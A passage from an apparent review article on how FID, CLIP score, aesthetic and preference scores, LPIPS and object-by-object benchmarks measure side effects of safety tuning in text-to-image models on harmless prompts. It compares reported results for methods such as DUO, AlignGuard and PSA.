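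They attribute this to how varied the photographs are. FID depends more on recall (how much of the photographs' variety the generated images cover) in a varied collection such as COCO, and more on precision (how realistic the individual images are) in a narrow one. On COCO, recall alone accounted for 83% of the variation in FID and precision alone for 68%. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity faces, recall accounted for 0.1% and precision for 95%. Most safety studies use COCO, so a lower FID may reflect broader coverage more than more realistic images.

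Changing the guidance scale can cause a similar conflict between metrics. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) tested this on MeanFlow, a generator that needs very few steps. FID was lowest when guidance had almost no effect, but that setting lowered CLIP score and PickScore, another preference score. MeanFlow also produced visibly distorted faces despite an FID as low as 3.85.

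This suggests one way FID could improve after safety tuning. If tuning weakened the model's response to text, the model might behave as though its guidance had been turned down, which would lower both FID and CLIP score. DES, which retrains the text encoder, fits that pattern. Yousaf and colleagues found that it lowered FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and CLIP score from 26.5 to 25.5, while object-by-object checks found more errors in the images. These results don't establish that explanation, but they show that a better FID can accompany worse prompt following.

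Another weakness of FID is the features it compares, which Inception-v3 learned by sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that FID can mislead on images unlike ImageNet's, such as human faces. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) reports that extra sampling steps lowered FID and sharpened edges but could make the structure of objects more abstract.

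Human judgements also diverge from FID. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), the generator CogView2 had the best FID, but human raters ranked it third for realism and Stable Diffusion first. *BAFIS* (2026) found a similar conflict for DALL-E 3, which consistently came last in human votes.

A worse FID does not prove damage either. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization* reports that ordinary Diffusion-DPO raised the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 13.05 to 18.02, while its GenEval score for prompt following rose from 0.42 to 0.48. It attributes part of the rise in FID to the training images, which were generated from users' prompts and differed from COCO photographs. Safety pairs are synthetic too, so safety tuning could raise FID just by moving the model's style towards that of its training images. A matched control would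 show how much of the rise came from this change in style.

### CLIP score compares a whole image with a whole prompt

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained them together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption would produce similar vectors. CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100:

CLIP score = 100 × (image vector · prompt vector) / (‖image vector‖ ‖prompt vector‖)

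Researchers average the CLIP score over all their images. Its scale depends on which version of CLIP they use and how they prepare the inputs. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026), for instance, uses OpenCLIP ViT-g/14, puts "A photo depicts" before each prompt and resizes the images before scoring them. Such differences probably explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 33.52 in Liu and colleagues' study while Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 26.5 in Yousaf and colleagues' study. That 7-point gap is several times larger than most of the effects discussed here.

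A small change in CLIP score can be important because good models have similar scores. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 33.52 and the much larger SDXL scored 35.60, a difference of 2.08 points. Their safety tuning lowered the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 1.20 points, more than half of that difference.

The average also doesn't show how a loss is distributed across images. The model that broke down after merging scored 4.80, which is roughly what a useless image would score. A fall of 1.20 from 33.52 could therefore mean that every image matches its prompt slightly less well, or that about one image in 24 is useless and the rest are unchanged. Publishing the distribution of scores, or at least the share of prompts with a large drop, would distinguish these cases.

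CLIP score is particularly weak at measuring whether an image gives each attribute to the right object. A text encoder that only added up a vector for each word would give "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" the same vector, so any image would get the same score for both prompts. CLIP's text encoder is more sophisticated, but *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that comparisons between images and text behave much like this. The paper also cites work showing that the text encoder handles numbers, spatial relations and negation poorly.

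An early example is unCLIP, an OpenAI model that generates images from CLIP vectors. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) reports that it often mixed up the colours of two objects, and suggests that CLIP vectors do not explicitly tie attributes to objects. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) points out that CLIP reduces each image to a single vector, which loses local detail, and that its training makes text categories compete, so a dominant attribute can suppress others in the same image.

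*Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Map Control of Diffusion Models* (2023) tested whether CLIP scores identify the correct colour of an object. The test used 100 images, containing 200 objects, that every participant in a user study had judged correct. Each object was scored against prompts naming each colour in the test set, and the correct colour got the highest score for only 43% of the objects. A safety-tuned model could therefore get many colours wrong without much effect on its CLIP score. In an example from Yousaf and colleagues, images with the wrong beak colour or the wrong vases scored higher than the base model's correct ones.

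CLIP-based measures can also miss part of the prompt or image. *ContextRef* (2023) notes that most CLIP text encoders accept at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a long prompt may have no effect on the score. The measures also use images cropped to the centre, which can remove objects near the edge.

Above a certain level, a higher CLIP score may not mean a better match between image and prompt. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* compared generated images with real COCO photographs. Images from Stable Diffusion and an older generator, LAFITE, had higher CLIP scores than the photographs, although human raters thought the photographs matched their captions best. A drop in CLIP score after safety tuning is still a useful warning, because the score responds to the general subject of an image. But an unchanged score is weak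 evidence that the model continues to get counts, colours and relations right.

### Aesthetic score leaves out the prompt

An aesthetic score is a predicted human rating of how attractive an image is. The most common predictor, LAION-Aesthetics, passes the image through CLIP's image encoder and feeds the resulting vector to a small network:

aesthetic score = g(image vector)

The aesthetic score comes from a network trained to reproduce ratings from 1 to 10. Because the prompt isn't an input, the score can rise while prompt following falls. If a user asks for three cracked cups in a dim kitchen and the model draws a sunlit valley, that picture may well score higher than one that matches the prompt.

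The predictor does not measure attractiveness in general either. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced the ratings behind it to three collections. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site and had an average of 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the rest were images containing logos, rated by 18 people. Most images in the second and third collections had a single rating. LAION's founder decided how to combine the collections largely according to his own taste.

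Taylor and colleagues then used the predictor to score about 330,000 works of art. Realistic landscapes, city scenes and portraits scored highest. On WikiArt, an online art collection, portraits had a median score of 5.90, nude paintings 5.45 and abstract paintings 4.94. Works by Pablo Picasso had a median of 5.51, while those by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, had a median of 7.09. None of the African, Islamic or Egyptian works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality.

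These preferences could distort comparisons between a base model and a safety-tuned one. If tuning replaces some bare skin with clothing in ordinary portraits, the aesthetic score might rise because the subject has changed, even if the model draws no better. The gap between nudes and portraits in WikiArt is only suggestive, since the paintings also differ in style and period.

Mood could have a similar effect. Taylor and colleagues cite a finding that photographs in contests with negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower ratings. If training on very positive rewritten prompts makes benign images more cheerful, the aesthetic score could rise even when the user wanted a gloomy picture.

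In another audit, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in images of faces while leaving everything else the same. In 210 real photographs, both changes tended to lower the LAION-Aesthetics score, and lightening or darkening the area outside the skin had an effect of similar size. In faces generated by SDXL, darkening the skin raised the score instead. Safety studies score generated images, so a shift in lighting after tuning could change the score for reasons unrelated to quality.

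### Preference scores mix appeal with prompt match

Preference models score an image using the prompt as well as the image, unlike the aesthetic predictor. PickScore was trained on human choices from Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 on human choices from the Human Preference Dataset v2. Both are fine-tuned CLIP models that compare an image vector with a prompt vector. ImageReward was also trained on human feedback, but it uses BLIP, which combines image and text features before the score is computed.

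PickScore is a cosine similarity multiplied by a learned constant. The sigmoid function, which also appears in the Diffusion-DPO loss, converts the difference between two images' scores into a prediction of how often people would prefer one to the other. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization* reports that Diffusion-DPO raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.14 to 21.34. If two images differ by that 0.20, people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring one about 55% of the time. A difference that looks tiny next to scores above 20 can therefore mean a modest but real shift in expected choices.

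A person choosing between two images considers both how they look and how well they fit the request, and the score combines the two. If safety tuning makes images prettier but less accurate, the gains and losses can cancel. In the paper's example from ordinary preference tuning, a method called SPO gave SDXL the highest HPSv2 score (29.21) and PickScore (23.11) among the methods compared. But it improved prompt following only slightly, because its training favoured fine details such as texture and lighting over content and layout. Xu also cites an argument that such reward models give low scores to deliberately unattractive images even when the prompt asks for them.

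PickScore may also underrate safety-tuned models. Xu describes an audit in which Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised image generators for various preference scores. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexual or otherwise unsafe images by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. If PickScore favours sexualised pictures of women, a safety-tuned model could score lower on harmless portraits because it no longer sexualises the women in them. The lower score would look like a drop in quality, though most users would see none. Researchers could check for this by reporting the score separately for prompts with and without people.

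### LPIPS measures change, which may or may not be damage

LPIPS compares two particular images. It passes both through a pretrained network, normalises the features at several layers, and calculates

LPIPS = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w × (features of image 1 − features of image 2)‖²

The weights w are learned from human judgements about which of two altered images looks more like an original. Identical images score zero. When the base and tuned models share a prompt and starting noise, as in the tests by Park and colleagues, any difference between their images comes from the tuning.

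LPIPS is therefore useful for detecting drift but a poor measure of whether the images got better or worse. If the base model draws a five-legged dog in a park and the tuned model draws a normal dog on a beach, LPIPS will be high even though the image has improved. Small changes early in denoising can alter the whole layout, so even harmless changes to the weights may produce a large distance.

An LPIPS value near zero is more informative, because images that barely change can't have become much worse. But LPIPS averages over positions, so a small local error, such as a beak that turns from yellow to grey, adds little to the value if the rest of the picture stays the same.

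### How large a change must be to mean anything

A tuned model's score will differ from the base model's partly by chance, because both scores depend on which images the models generate. Chong and Forsyth calculated FID 50 times for each of five generators, using 50,000 new images each time, and found standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.06. This noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images, so it would be about 0.1 with 10,000 images and 0.2 with 3,000.

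*Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* uses a more cautious margin of ±0.4 for 10,000 images, which scales in the same way to about ±0.7 for 3,000. These margins are rough, because Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that FID gets noisier as the generated images differ more from the photographs, and FIDs near 70 indicate a large difference.

By that standard, sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the 1.19-point rise that Liu and colleagues found with 3,000 captions or the 1.00-point improvement for DES with 10,000 images. But the warning-sign version of Liu and colleagues' method differed from the base model by only 0.24, well within the margin, so its FID doesn't show whether ordinary images changed.

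CLIP score is less noisy because it is a simple average. Suppose individual images have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 3,000 images per model, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√(3²/3,000 + 3²/3,000) ≈ 0.08

so a difference of more than about 0.15 is unlikely to be chance. Using the same prompts and starting noise for both models usually makes the comparison more precise still, because hard prompts lower both scores together. *Posterior Matching Distillation* matches the random seeds across models in this way. Drops of a full point in CLIP score are therefore far too large to dismiss as sampling noise, even though it may be unclear what they mean.

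None of these margins covers variation between training runs. Training the same model again with a different random seed would give different weights and slightly different scores, however many images researchers generate from each. Researchers can test whether one tuned model's images changed, but to attribute a one-point shift to the safety method in general, they would need to train several models and compare the shift with the spread in their scores.

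### Newer scores fix some of these faults

Several replacements for FID keep the comparison between sets of images but change the features or the distance. *M3-Score* (2026) describes two of them, KID and CMMD. Both use the maximum mean discrepancy, which depends on a function k that is large when two images have similar features:

MMD² = average k(photo, photo) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(photo, generated)

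If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. Unlike FID, this distance has an unbiased estimate and doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian. KID uses Inception features, while CMMD uses CLIP's image vectors, which capture more of an image's content. CMMD also needs fewer images. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) uses 2,000 images and calls CMMD "the modern standard", though it adds that its method scores worse on CMMD for making images more varied, which was the method's purpose.

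A third option, FD-DINOv2, keeps FID's formula but takes its features from DINOv2, a more recent image network. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports both CMMD and FD-DINOv2 alongside FID. They usually agreed on which method was best, except for one generator that also uses DINOv2 features. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure in that case.

Lee and Pak found that KID and FD-DINOv2 depend on the choice of reference photographs just as FID does. *CADMA* (2026) points out that FID and CMMD both combine realism and variety in one number, so a change could come from either. A safety study could report precision and recall separately to show which changed. None of these distances takes into account which prompt produced which image.

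For prompt following, VQAScore is a closer substitute for CLIP score. It is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. *Diversify Diffusion* cites evidence that VQAScore agrees well with human judgement on prompts with several parts, where CLIP-based scores often stop rising. A single probability doesn't identify which object is missing or which colour is wrong. Identifying these errors requires a separate question about each object and colour.

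| Score | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Broad changes in realism or variety, given enough images | Images that don't match their prompts; whether realism or variety changed |
| KID, CMMD, FD-DINOv2 | Broad changes, with less bias (KID, CMMD) or richer features (CMMD, FD-DINOv2) | Images that don't match their prompts; whether realism or variety changed |
| CLIP score | Loss of the prompt's general subject | Many errors in counts, relations, and which attribute belongs to which object |
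| VQAScore | Mismatches with the prompt, including many in prompts with several parts | Which part of the prompt went wrong |
| Aesthetic score | Changes in predicted appeal, according to a narrow set of raters | Any failure to follow the prompt; quality in styles those raters disliked |
| PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward | Changes in which image people would probably choose | Whether appeal or prompt match changed; losses in one that gains in the other offset |
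| LPIPS | How far a tuned model's images have moved from the base model's | Whether the change is for better or worse; small local errors |

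## What the makers of safety-tuned models report on harmless prompts

In most published tests, safety tuning lowers CLIP score on benign prompts by about one or two points and changes FID by less than two points, while usually cutting the share of unsafe images by half or more. Developers tend to treat the CLIP and FID changes as negligible. Some are too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but FID rose by 6.30 points in one test and by 4.76 in another.

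### Changes from each study's own base model

The table below covers four methods. DUO, by Park and colleagues, and AlignGuard, by Liu and colleagues, train low-rank adapters on pairs of safe and unsafe images. Personalized Safety Alignment (PSA), by Lei and colleagues, also trains on pairs, but freezes the denoiser and adds attention layers that take in a user's profile. These layers amount to 2.5% of the parameters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12% for SDXL. *SafeDiffusion-R1* trains the generator with a reward instead of fixed pairs.

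Each figure is the change from the base model in the same study, because FID and CLIP score depend on measurement details that differ between studies. The benign prompts are COCO captions for DUO (30,000), AlignGuard (3,000) and PSA (10,000), and GenEval prompts for SafeDiffusion-R1. IP changes are measured on each study's own unsafe prompts, and HPSv2.1 changes are multiplied by 100.

| Method and base model | Setting | Safety | FID | CLIP score | Other scores |
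|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity, β = 500 | About 90% of attacks fail | +0.13 | −11.07 (probably a misprint) | – |
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity, β = 250 | About 90% of attacks fail | +0.07 | −0.11 | – |
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Violence, β = 1,000 | Weaker than for nudity | −0.15 | – | – |
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Violence, β = 500 | Weaker than for nudity | +4.76 | – | – |
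| DUO, Stable Diffusion 3 | Nudity, β = 500 | – | −0.57 | – | – |
| DUO, Stable Diffusion 3 | Nudity, β = 250 | – | −1.34 | – | – |
| AlignGuard, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Seven harm categories | IP −0.44 | +1.19 | −1.20 | – |
| AlignGuard, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Seven harm categories | IP −0.39 | +1.54 | −0.86 | – |
| AlignGuard, SDXL | Seven harm categories | IP −0.40 | +6.30 | −0.93 | – |
| PSA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Most permissive profile | IP −0.25 | – | −1.38 | HPSv2.1 +0.94, aesthetic +0.06 |
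| PSA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Strictest profile | IP −0.30 | – | −1.86 | HPSv2.1 +0.79, aesthetic +0.02 |
| PSA, SDXL | Most permissive profile | IP −0.19 | – | +0.32 | HPSv2.1 +1.82, aesthetic +0.15 |
| PSA, SDXL | Strictest profile | IP −0.48 | – | −1.74 | HPSv2.1 +0.32, aesthetic −0.39 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Reward-based training | Inappropriate images −31 percentage points | – | – | GenEval +5.75 |

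Leaving aside the probable misprint, CLIP score falls in seven of eight comparisons. FID has no such consistent direction.

### FID barely moves for nudity but can rise sharply for violence

Removing nudity with DUO had little measurable effect on ordinary images. With 30,000 images, a cautious estimate of the noise in FID is about ±0.2, and neither nudity model's FID changed by more than that. At β = 250, the CLIP score fell from 30.95 to 30.84. With so many prompts, this drop could be real, but it is only about a tenth of the drop Liu and colleagues found with AlignGuard.

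Park and colleagues list a CLIP score of 19.88 at β = 500, which is almost certainly a misprint. A score that low would mean that the images had largely stopped matching their prompts, yet they describe their CLIP scores as comparable to those of other methods. A higher β also keeps the model closer to its starting point, so the model at β = 500 should not be far worse than the one at β = 250.

DUO's nudity models produced images about as close to the base model's, measured by LPIPS, as those from SPM, a concept-erasure method that trains very small adapters, and they resisted attacks much better. As Park and colleagues lowered β, safety at first improved with little change to the images. Past a certain point, lowering β further improved safety only slightly and moved the images rapidly away from the base model's. Park and colleagues recommend β = 500 against attackers who can only send prompts,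 and β = 250 against attackers who have the model's weights.

Park and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds and got similar curves of safety against LPIPS. They give no error bars for FID or CLIP score, however, so the seed tests don't show how much those scores would vary between runs.

For violence, the result depends heavily on β. At β = 1,000, FID fell slightly, from 13.52 to 13.37, but at β = 500 it rose to 18.28. That rise is more than 20 times the noise margin and larger than the rises for the three concept-erasure methods in the same comparison, which ranged from 0.01 for SPM to 3.35 for ESD.

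Park and colleagues say that violence removal preserves the original model about as well as existing methods do. The FID at β = 1,000 supports this, but the FID at β = 500 does not. They used β = 500 for their example images of the model resisting Ring-A-Bell attacks, so that setting was not merely a stress test.

The nudity and violence results may differ because the violence model combines four adapters, whose changes to the denoiser could add up. Violence may also be harder to separate from ordinary content. FID can't distinguish between these explanations.

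### CLIP score falls on all three AlignGuard models

Liu and colleagues applied the same method to three generators, so readers can check whether the side effects recur. They measured IP on their own test prompts and on two human-written sets, I2P and the 932 prompts of Unsafe Diffusion. The safety gains carried over to the human-written prompts. On I2P, IP fell from 0.36 to 0.11 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.35 to 0.12 for version 2.1, and from 0.31 to 0.08 for SDXL.

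CLIP score fell on all three models:

- from 33.52 to 32.32 on Stable Diffusion 1.5
- from 34.99 to 34.13 on Stable Diffusion 2.1
- from 35.60 to 34.67 on SDXL

With 3,000 captions, chance could explain a drop of about 0.15, and each of these drops is several times that. The score also fell on every model, so a single unlucky training run is unlikely to be the cause.

FID also rose on all three models. It went from 69.77 to 70.96 on version 1.5 and from 70.45 to 71.99 on version 2.1, increases of about twice the noise margin of ±0.7. On SDXL it went from 68.90 to 75.20, an increase of nine times the margin. Liu and colleagues call the results consistent across models, but they support this with the IP figures and don't discuss SDXL's FID.

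Liu and colleagues also tested variety, using LPIPS to measure how different a model's outputs are from one another over 2,100 pairs of images. The average distance stayed at 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell from 0.62 to 0.59 for SDXL. They regard this as a minimal difference. Still, a loss of variety may help explain their FID results on COCO, because FID is sensitive to how much of the photographs' variety a model covers and would move in the direction they observed.

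The safety signal may not have caused all of the 6.30-point rise, because ordinary preference tuning can also raise SDXL's FID. A matched control would show how much of the rise comes from further training on synthetic pictures.

### How much of AlignGuard's loss was avoidable

AlignGuard's headline CLIP score depends on how its adapters are merged after training. Liu and colleagues train a separate adapter for each of seven categories of harm, then merge them with a procedure called Co-Merge. They run K unsafe prompts through the model with each adapter in turn and record how strongly every neuron responds. For each neuron position, the merged adapter takes the weights from the adapter that responded most strongly on the most prompts.

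The main results use K = 100. Liu and colleagues also report results for smaller values of K and for adapters trained on part of the data. All of these results use Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose base model has an IP of 0.51, an FID of 69.77 and a CLIP score of 33.52.

| Version | IP | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, K = 10 | 0.08 | 70.73 | 33.35 |
| All data, K = 50 | 0.08 | 70.48 | 33.34 |
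| All data, K = 100 (headline) | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| 10% of data | 0.10 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% of data | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% of data | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |

With K = 50, CLIP score falls by only 0.18 from the base model, compared with 1.20 in the headline version. Going from 50 prompts to 100 therefore accounts for 85% of the loss, but lowers IP by only 0.01. Even that gain is doubtful, because an IP of 0.08 is already close to the 0.06 that the classifiers give for harmless COCO captions. If the figures are right, a developer could use 50 prompts and get nearly all of AlignGuard's safety with hardly any drop in CLIP score.

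CLIP score hardly changes between K = 10 and K = 50 but drops by a full point, to 32.32, at K = 100. This headline figure may be a misprint for 33.32, which would fit the series much better. But 32.32 fits well with the results Liu and colleagues got when they varied the rank of the adapters, where CLIP score fell steadily from 32.87 at rank 2 to 32.32 at rank 4 and 31.91 at rank 8. Repeating the merge with several random samples of prompts would show whether K affects CLIP score this much.

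The model trained on 10% of the data was safer than the one trained on 50%, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as the expected decline with smaller datasets. CLIP score stayed near 27 at all three partial sizes and was about five points higher with the full dataset.

A CLIP score of 27 would be more than six points below the base model's, over twice the drop from removing the loss term that pairs the safe image with its own prompt. FID was only one or two points higher than with all the data. In a different test, another merging method lowered the CLIP score to 28.85, and FID rose to 79.79.

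The jump may have occurred because Liu and colleagues scored the partial-data models with a different version of CLIP, which could shift every score by several points. If so, the jump is a measurement error and the main result stands. This wouldn't explain the uneven IP figures, though, which suggest that results vary considerably between training runs.

If the jump is real, a developer with half as much data would badly damage prompt following. Scoring the base model and all four tuned models with the same CLIP version would show whether it is real.

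### Preference scores can rise while CLIP score falls

Lei and colleagues measured image quality with HPSv2.1 (a preference score) and aesthetic score, and also measured CLIP score. They tested five user profiles, from L1 (the most permissive) to L5 (the strictest). On Stable Diffusion 1.5, every profile had higher HPSv2.1 and aesthetic scores than the base model, but its CLIP score was 1.38 to 1.86 points lower. The images apparently became more attractive but matched their captions less well.

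SDXL did better with the permissive profile, which improved all three scores. Lei and colleagues attribute this to relaxing overcautious constraints, but that can't explain why the tuned model beats an untuned SDXL, which has no safety training to relax. The L1 profile still reduced IP on their unsafe prompts from 0.580 to 0.390.

More likely, the training itself improved the images. The training set consists of generated pictures at 1024 × 1024 resolution and includes safe prompts paired with matching images. Such general improvement can hide an alignment tax.

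Comparing the L1 and L5 profiles removes some of this ambiguity, because the trained weights are the same and only the profile given to the model changes.

| Change from L1 to L5 | IP | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 × 100 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.05 | −0.48 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| SDXL | −0.29 | −2.06 | −1.50 | −0.54 |

All three quality scores fall on both models as the profile becomes stricter, and they fall much further on SDXL, where safety also improves more. Comparing profiles gives better evidence that safety tuning lowers quality than comparing with the base model, because the amount and type of training are the same. The control is imperfect because the profiles also differ in personal characteristics such as age and religion, which could affect the images in other ways, and because any harm common to both profiles would not appear in the difference.

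An ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests that large safety gains don't have to lower CLIP score. Lei and colleagues trained one version that received only a list of banned and allowed categories. The share of images that a vision-language model classified as unsafe fell from 78.5% to 29.4%, while CLIP score rose slightly, from 33.47 to 33.58. Adding the personal profile reduced the unsafe share further, to 26.6%, but lowered CLIP score to 32.15.

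The base model's score is almost the same as its 33.40 on COCO, so these CLIP scores probably come from benign prompts too. If so, nearly all of the safety gain came without a loss in CLIP score, and the last 2.8 percentage points came with a loss of 1.43. Like the change from K = 50 to K = 100 in AlignGuard, this suggests that much of the reported loss comes from particular design choices rather than from making the model safer.

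A version given only the personal profile had a CLIP score of 33.51, so the drop appeared only when Lei and colleagues combined both kinds of information. They conclude that the full version performs best on every metric, but its CLIP score was the lowest in the ablation.

### Methods designed to limit the damage

*SafeDiffusion-R1* argues that training on a fixed set of images makes generators lose what they had learned and produce worse pictures. Its method instead scores several images that the model generates for each prompt during training. Images that score above the average for their prompt become more likely, and the others become less likely.

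The score comes from HPSv2. When a prompt is unsafe, the method first shifts the prompt's vector towards safe descriptions:

shifted prompt vector = normalised (prompt vector + α × safety direction)

The safety direction points from the average vector of unsafe descriptions to the average vector of safe ones, and α controls the size of the shift. With this shift, an image of a clothed person can score better than a nude on a prompt that asks for nudity. For benign prompts, the reward uses the original vector, so the model still learns to match the text.

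On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections from 646 to 15. The score on GenEval, the only object-focused test of prompt following in the main table, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, so a model can become both safer and better at following prompts.

The 5.75-point improvement suggests that training on benign prompts can compensate for any harm from the safety signal, but it doesn't show that the safety training did no harm. Most versions of the method trained on benign prompts written in the style of GenEval, with a reward for matching them. A model trained on only those prompts might have improved more.

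*SafetyBPO* (Wu, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) keeps preference pairs but trains two models, one on positive preferences and one on negative ones, and uses both to guide generation. IP fell from 0.38 to 0.11 on I2P, and from 0.49–0.71 to 0.036–0.16 on four sets of adversarial prompts.

The supplement to *SafetyBPO* tests versions of the method with parts missing. Training only on preferences for safe images sometimes produced distorted pictures, with unnatural poses or oversimplified scenes. Adding negative preferences between images made suppression more consistent but could remove structural detail. Preferring safe prompts over unsafe ones in the positive model caused "semantic collapse", in which the images became badly distorted.

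These observations come from example images for unsafe prompts, and the supplement gives no FID or CLIP score for harmless ones. The examples show that the training can damage more than the unsafe content, but not whether it also damages images for harmless prompts. Wu and colleagues also provide scripts for computing both scores, so other researchers can test this. Tests should use the same guidance scale for every model, since combining two models to guide generation could itself change both scores.

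### Results on newer generators are scarce

Most of the benign-prompt results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, which all use a U-Net as the denoiser. Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use a transformer instead. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeRoPE* that existing safety methods often need a lot of computation and are designed for U-Nets, which makes them hard to apply directly to transformers.

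Park and colleagues applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, and FID fell from 21.83 to 21.26 at β = 500 and to 20.49 at β = 250. DUO therefore works on at least one transformer without raising FID, but the lower scores are not good evidence that the images got better. The untuned Stable Diffusion 3 has a much worse FID than the older version 1.4 (21.83 against 13.52), so FID on COCO evidently measures something other than what makes newer generators better.

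FID also improved more with the weaker restraint. Tuning could have made the images more varied, or made the model follow its prompts less closely, as lowering guidance does. CLIP scores for the same images would help show which happened, and questions about individual objects would help more.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) also covers newer models, including those trained with flow matching, which learn a continuous path from noise to images. But its method leaves the generator's weights unchanged. A small separate network monitors the image as it forms and sets how strongly to suppress unsafe content. When it applies no suppression, the generator behaves exactly as before. Good results from such a system would therefore provide little evidence about the side effects of tuning a generator.

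Few comparable results exist for safety preference tuning on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image. Results from older models may not predict how these models would respond, since AlignGuard raised SDXL's FID much more than that of the smaller models. Fu and colleagues found that ordinary preference tuning either eliminated most of FLUX's GenEval score or barely changed it, depending on the learning rate.

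### What developers conclude from these numbers

Developers often describe the drawbacks of safety tuning as problems with other methods. Lei and colleagues say that existing approaches incur an "alignment tax" and that theirs mitigates it. Han and Lee describe loss of quality as common among existing methods. In *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods either fail to guarantee safety or do not easily balance it with image quality.

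AlignGuard had a better FID and CLIP score than the three other safety methods Liu and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This suggests that it does less damage than those methods, but doesn't show that it does no damage. The advantage also depends on how well Liu and colleagues set up the competing methods, and AlignGuard has done less well in tests by other groups.

The AlignGuard paper's stronger claim, that the method does not affect generation on safe prompts, conflicts with its own results. CLIP score fell and FID rose on all three models, by more than sampling noise would explain. These are raw changes, not measurements of the alignment tax, but anyone who replaces a base model with its tuned version should expect slightly worse scores on ordinary prompts.

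DUO's nudity results come closest to supporting a claim of no damage. The changes are tiny, the test used 30,000 captions, and LPIPS scores were similar across four training runs. But these models also had the narrowest target, nudity alone, whereas AlignGuard covered 723 harmful concepts. When the target was violence, DUO's FID rose by almost five points at one of the settings Park and colleagues used to demonstrate its safety.

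## Prompt following checked object by object

Developers of safety-tuned models usually measure prompt following with CLIP score. Yousaf and colleagues instead checked individual objects, counts, colours and relations, and found that most of the safety methods they tested did clearly worse than the base model. AlignGuard, the only preference-tuned model among them, scored 75.9 on their main test, compared with 79.1 for the base model. Yousaf and colleagues attribute such losses to changes in the text encoder, but AlignGuard does not change the text encoder, so its loss must have another cause.

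### How a prompt becomes a list of checks

Four benchmarks break prompts into parts that software can check. To see how they differ, suppose the prompt is "a green bench and a red car" and the generator draws both objects in green.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to list the elements of the prompt: green, bench, red and car. GPT-3 then writes two questions about each element, one with the answer "yes" ("Is the car red?") and one whose answer is the element itself ("What colour is the car?"). A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and *TIFA* discards any question on which the two models disagree. A vision-language model, the judge, answers the rest by looking at the image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. If all eight questions remain and the judge describes the image accurately, its two answers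 about the car's colour don't match, and the image scores 6/8, or 75%.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is stricter. It fills fixed templates with common objects, so each prompt specifies exactly what the image should contain. An object detector looks for a bench and a car. The software then crops each object, replaces its background with grey, and uses CLIP to pick the best match from 11 colours. An image passes only if it matches the prompt in every respect, so the green car scores 0. The 553 prompts cover six tasks: single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, relative position, and attribute binding, which means giving two objects their own colours. The overall score is the average of the six task scores.

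The bench and the car come from *T2I-CompBench++*, a collection of 8,000 prompts in eight categories by Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023). They ask a vision-language model "a green bench?" and "a red car?" separately, then multiply the probabilities of "yes". An image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09. For counting, each kind of object gets half its credit for appearing and half for appearing in the right number, so an image with one pear and two knives scores 0.75 on "one pear and three knives".

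*ELLA* (2024) introduced DPG-Bench, which tests much longer prompts. GPT-4 wrote them as paragraph-length descriptions full of objects, attributes and relationships. Researchers generate four images per prompt, average the answers to each prompt's questions, then average over prompts. If a prompt described the bench, the car and the street around them, the wrong colour might affect one question in twenty.

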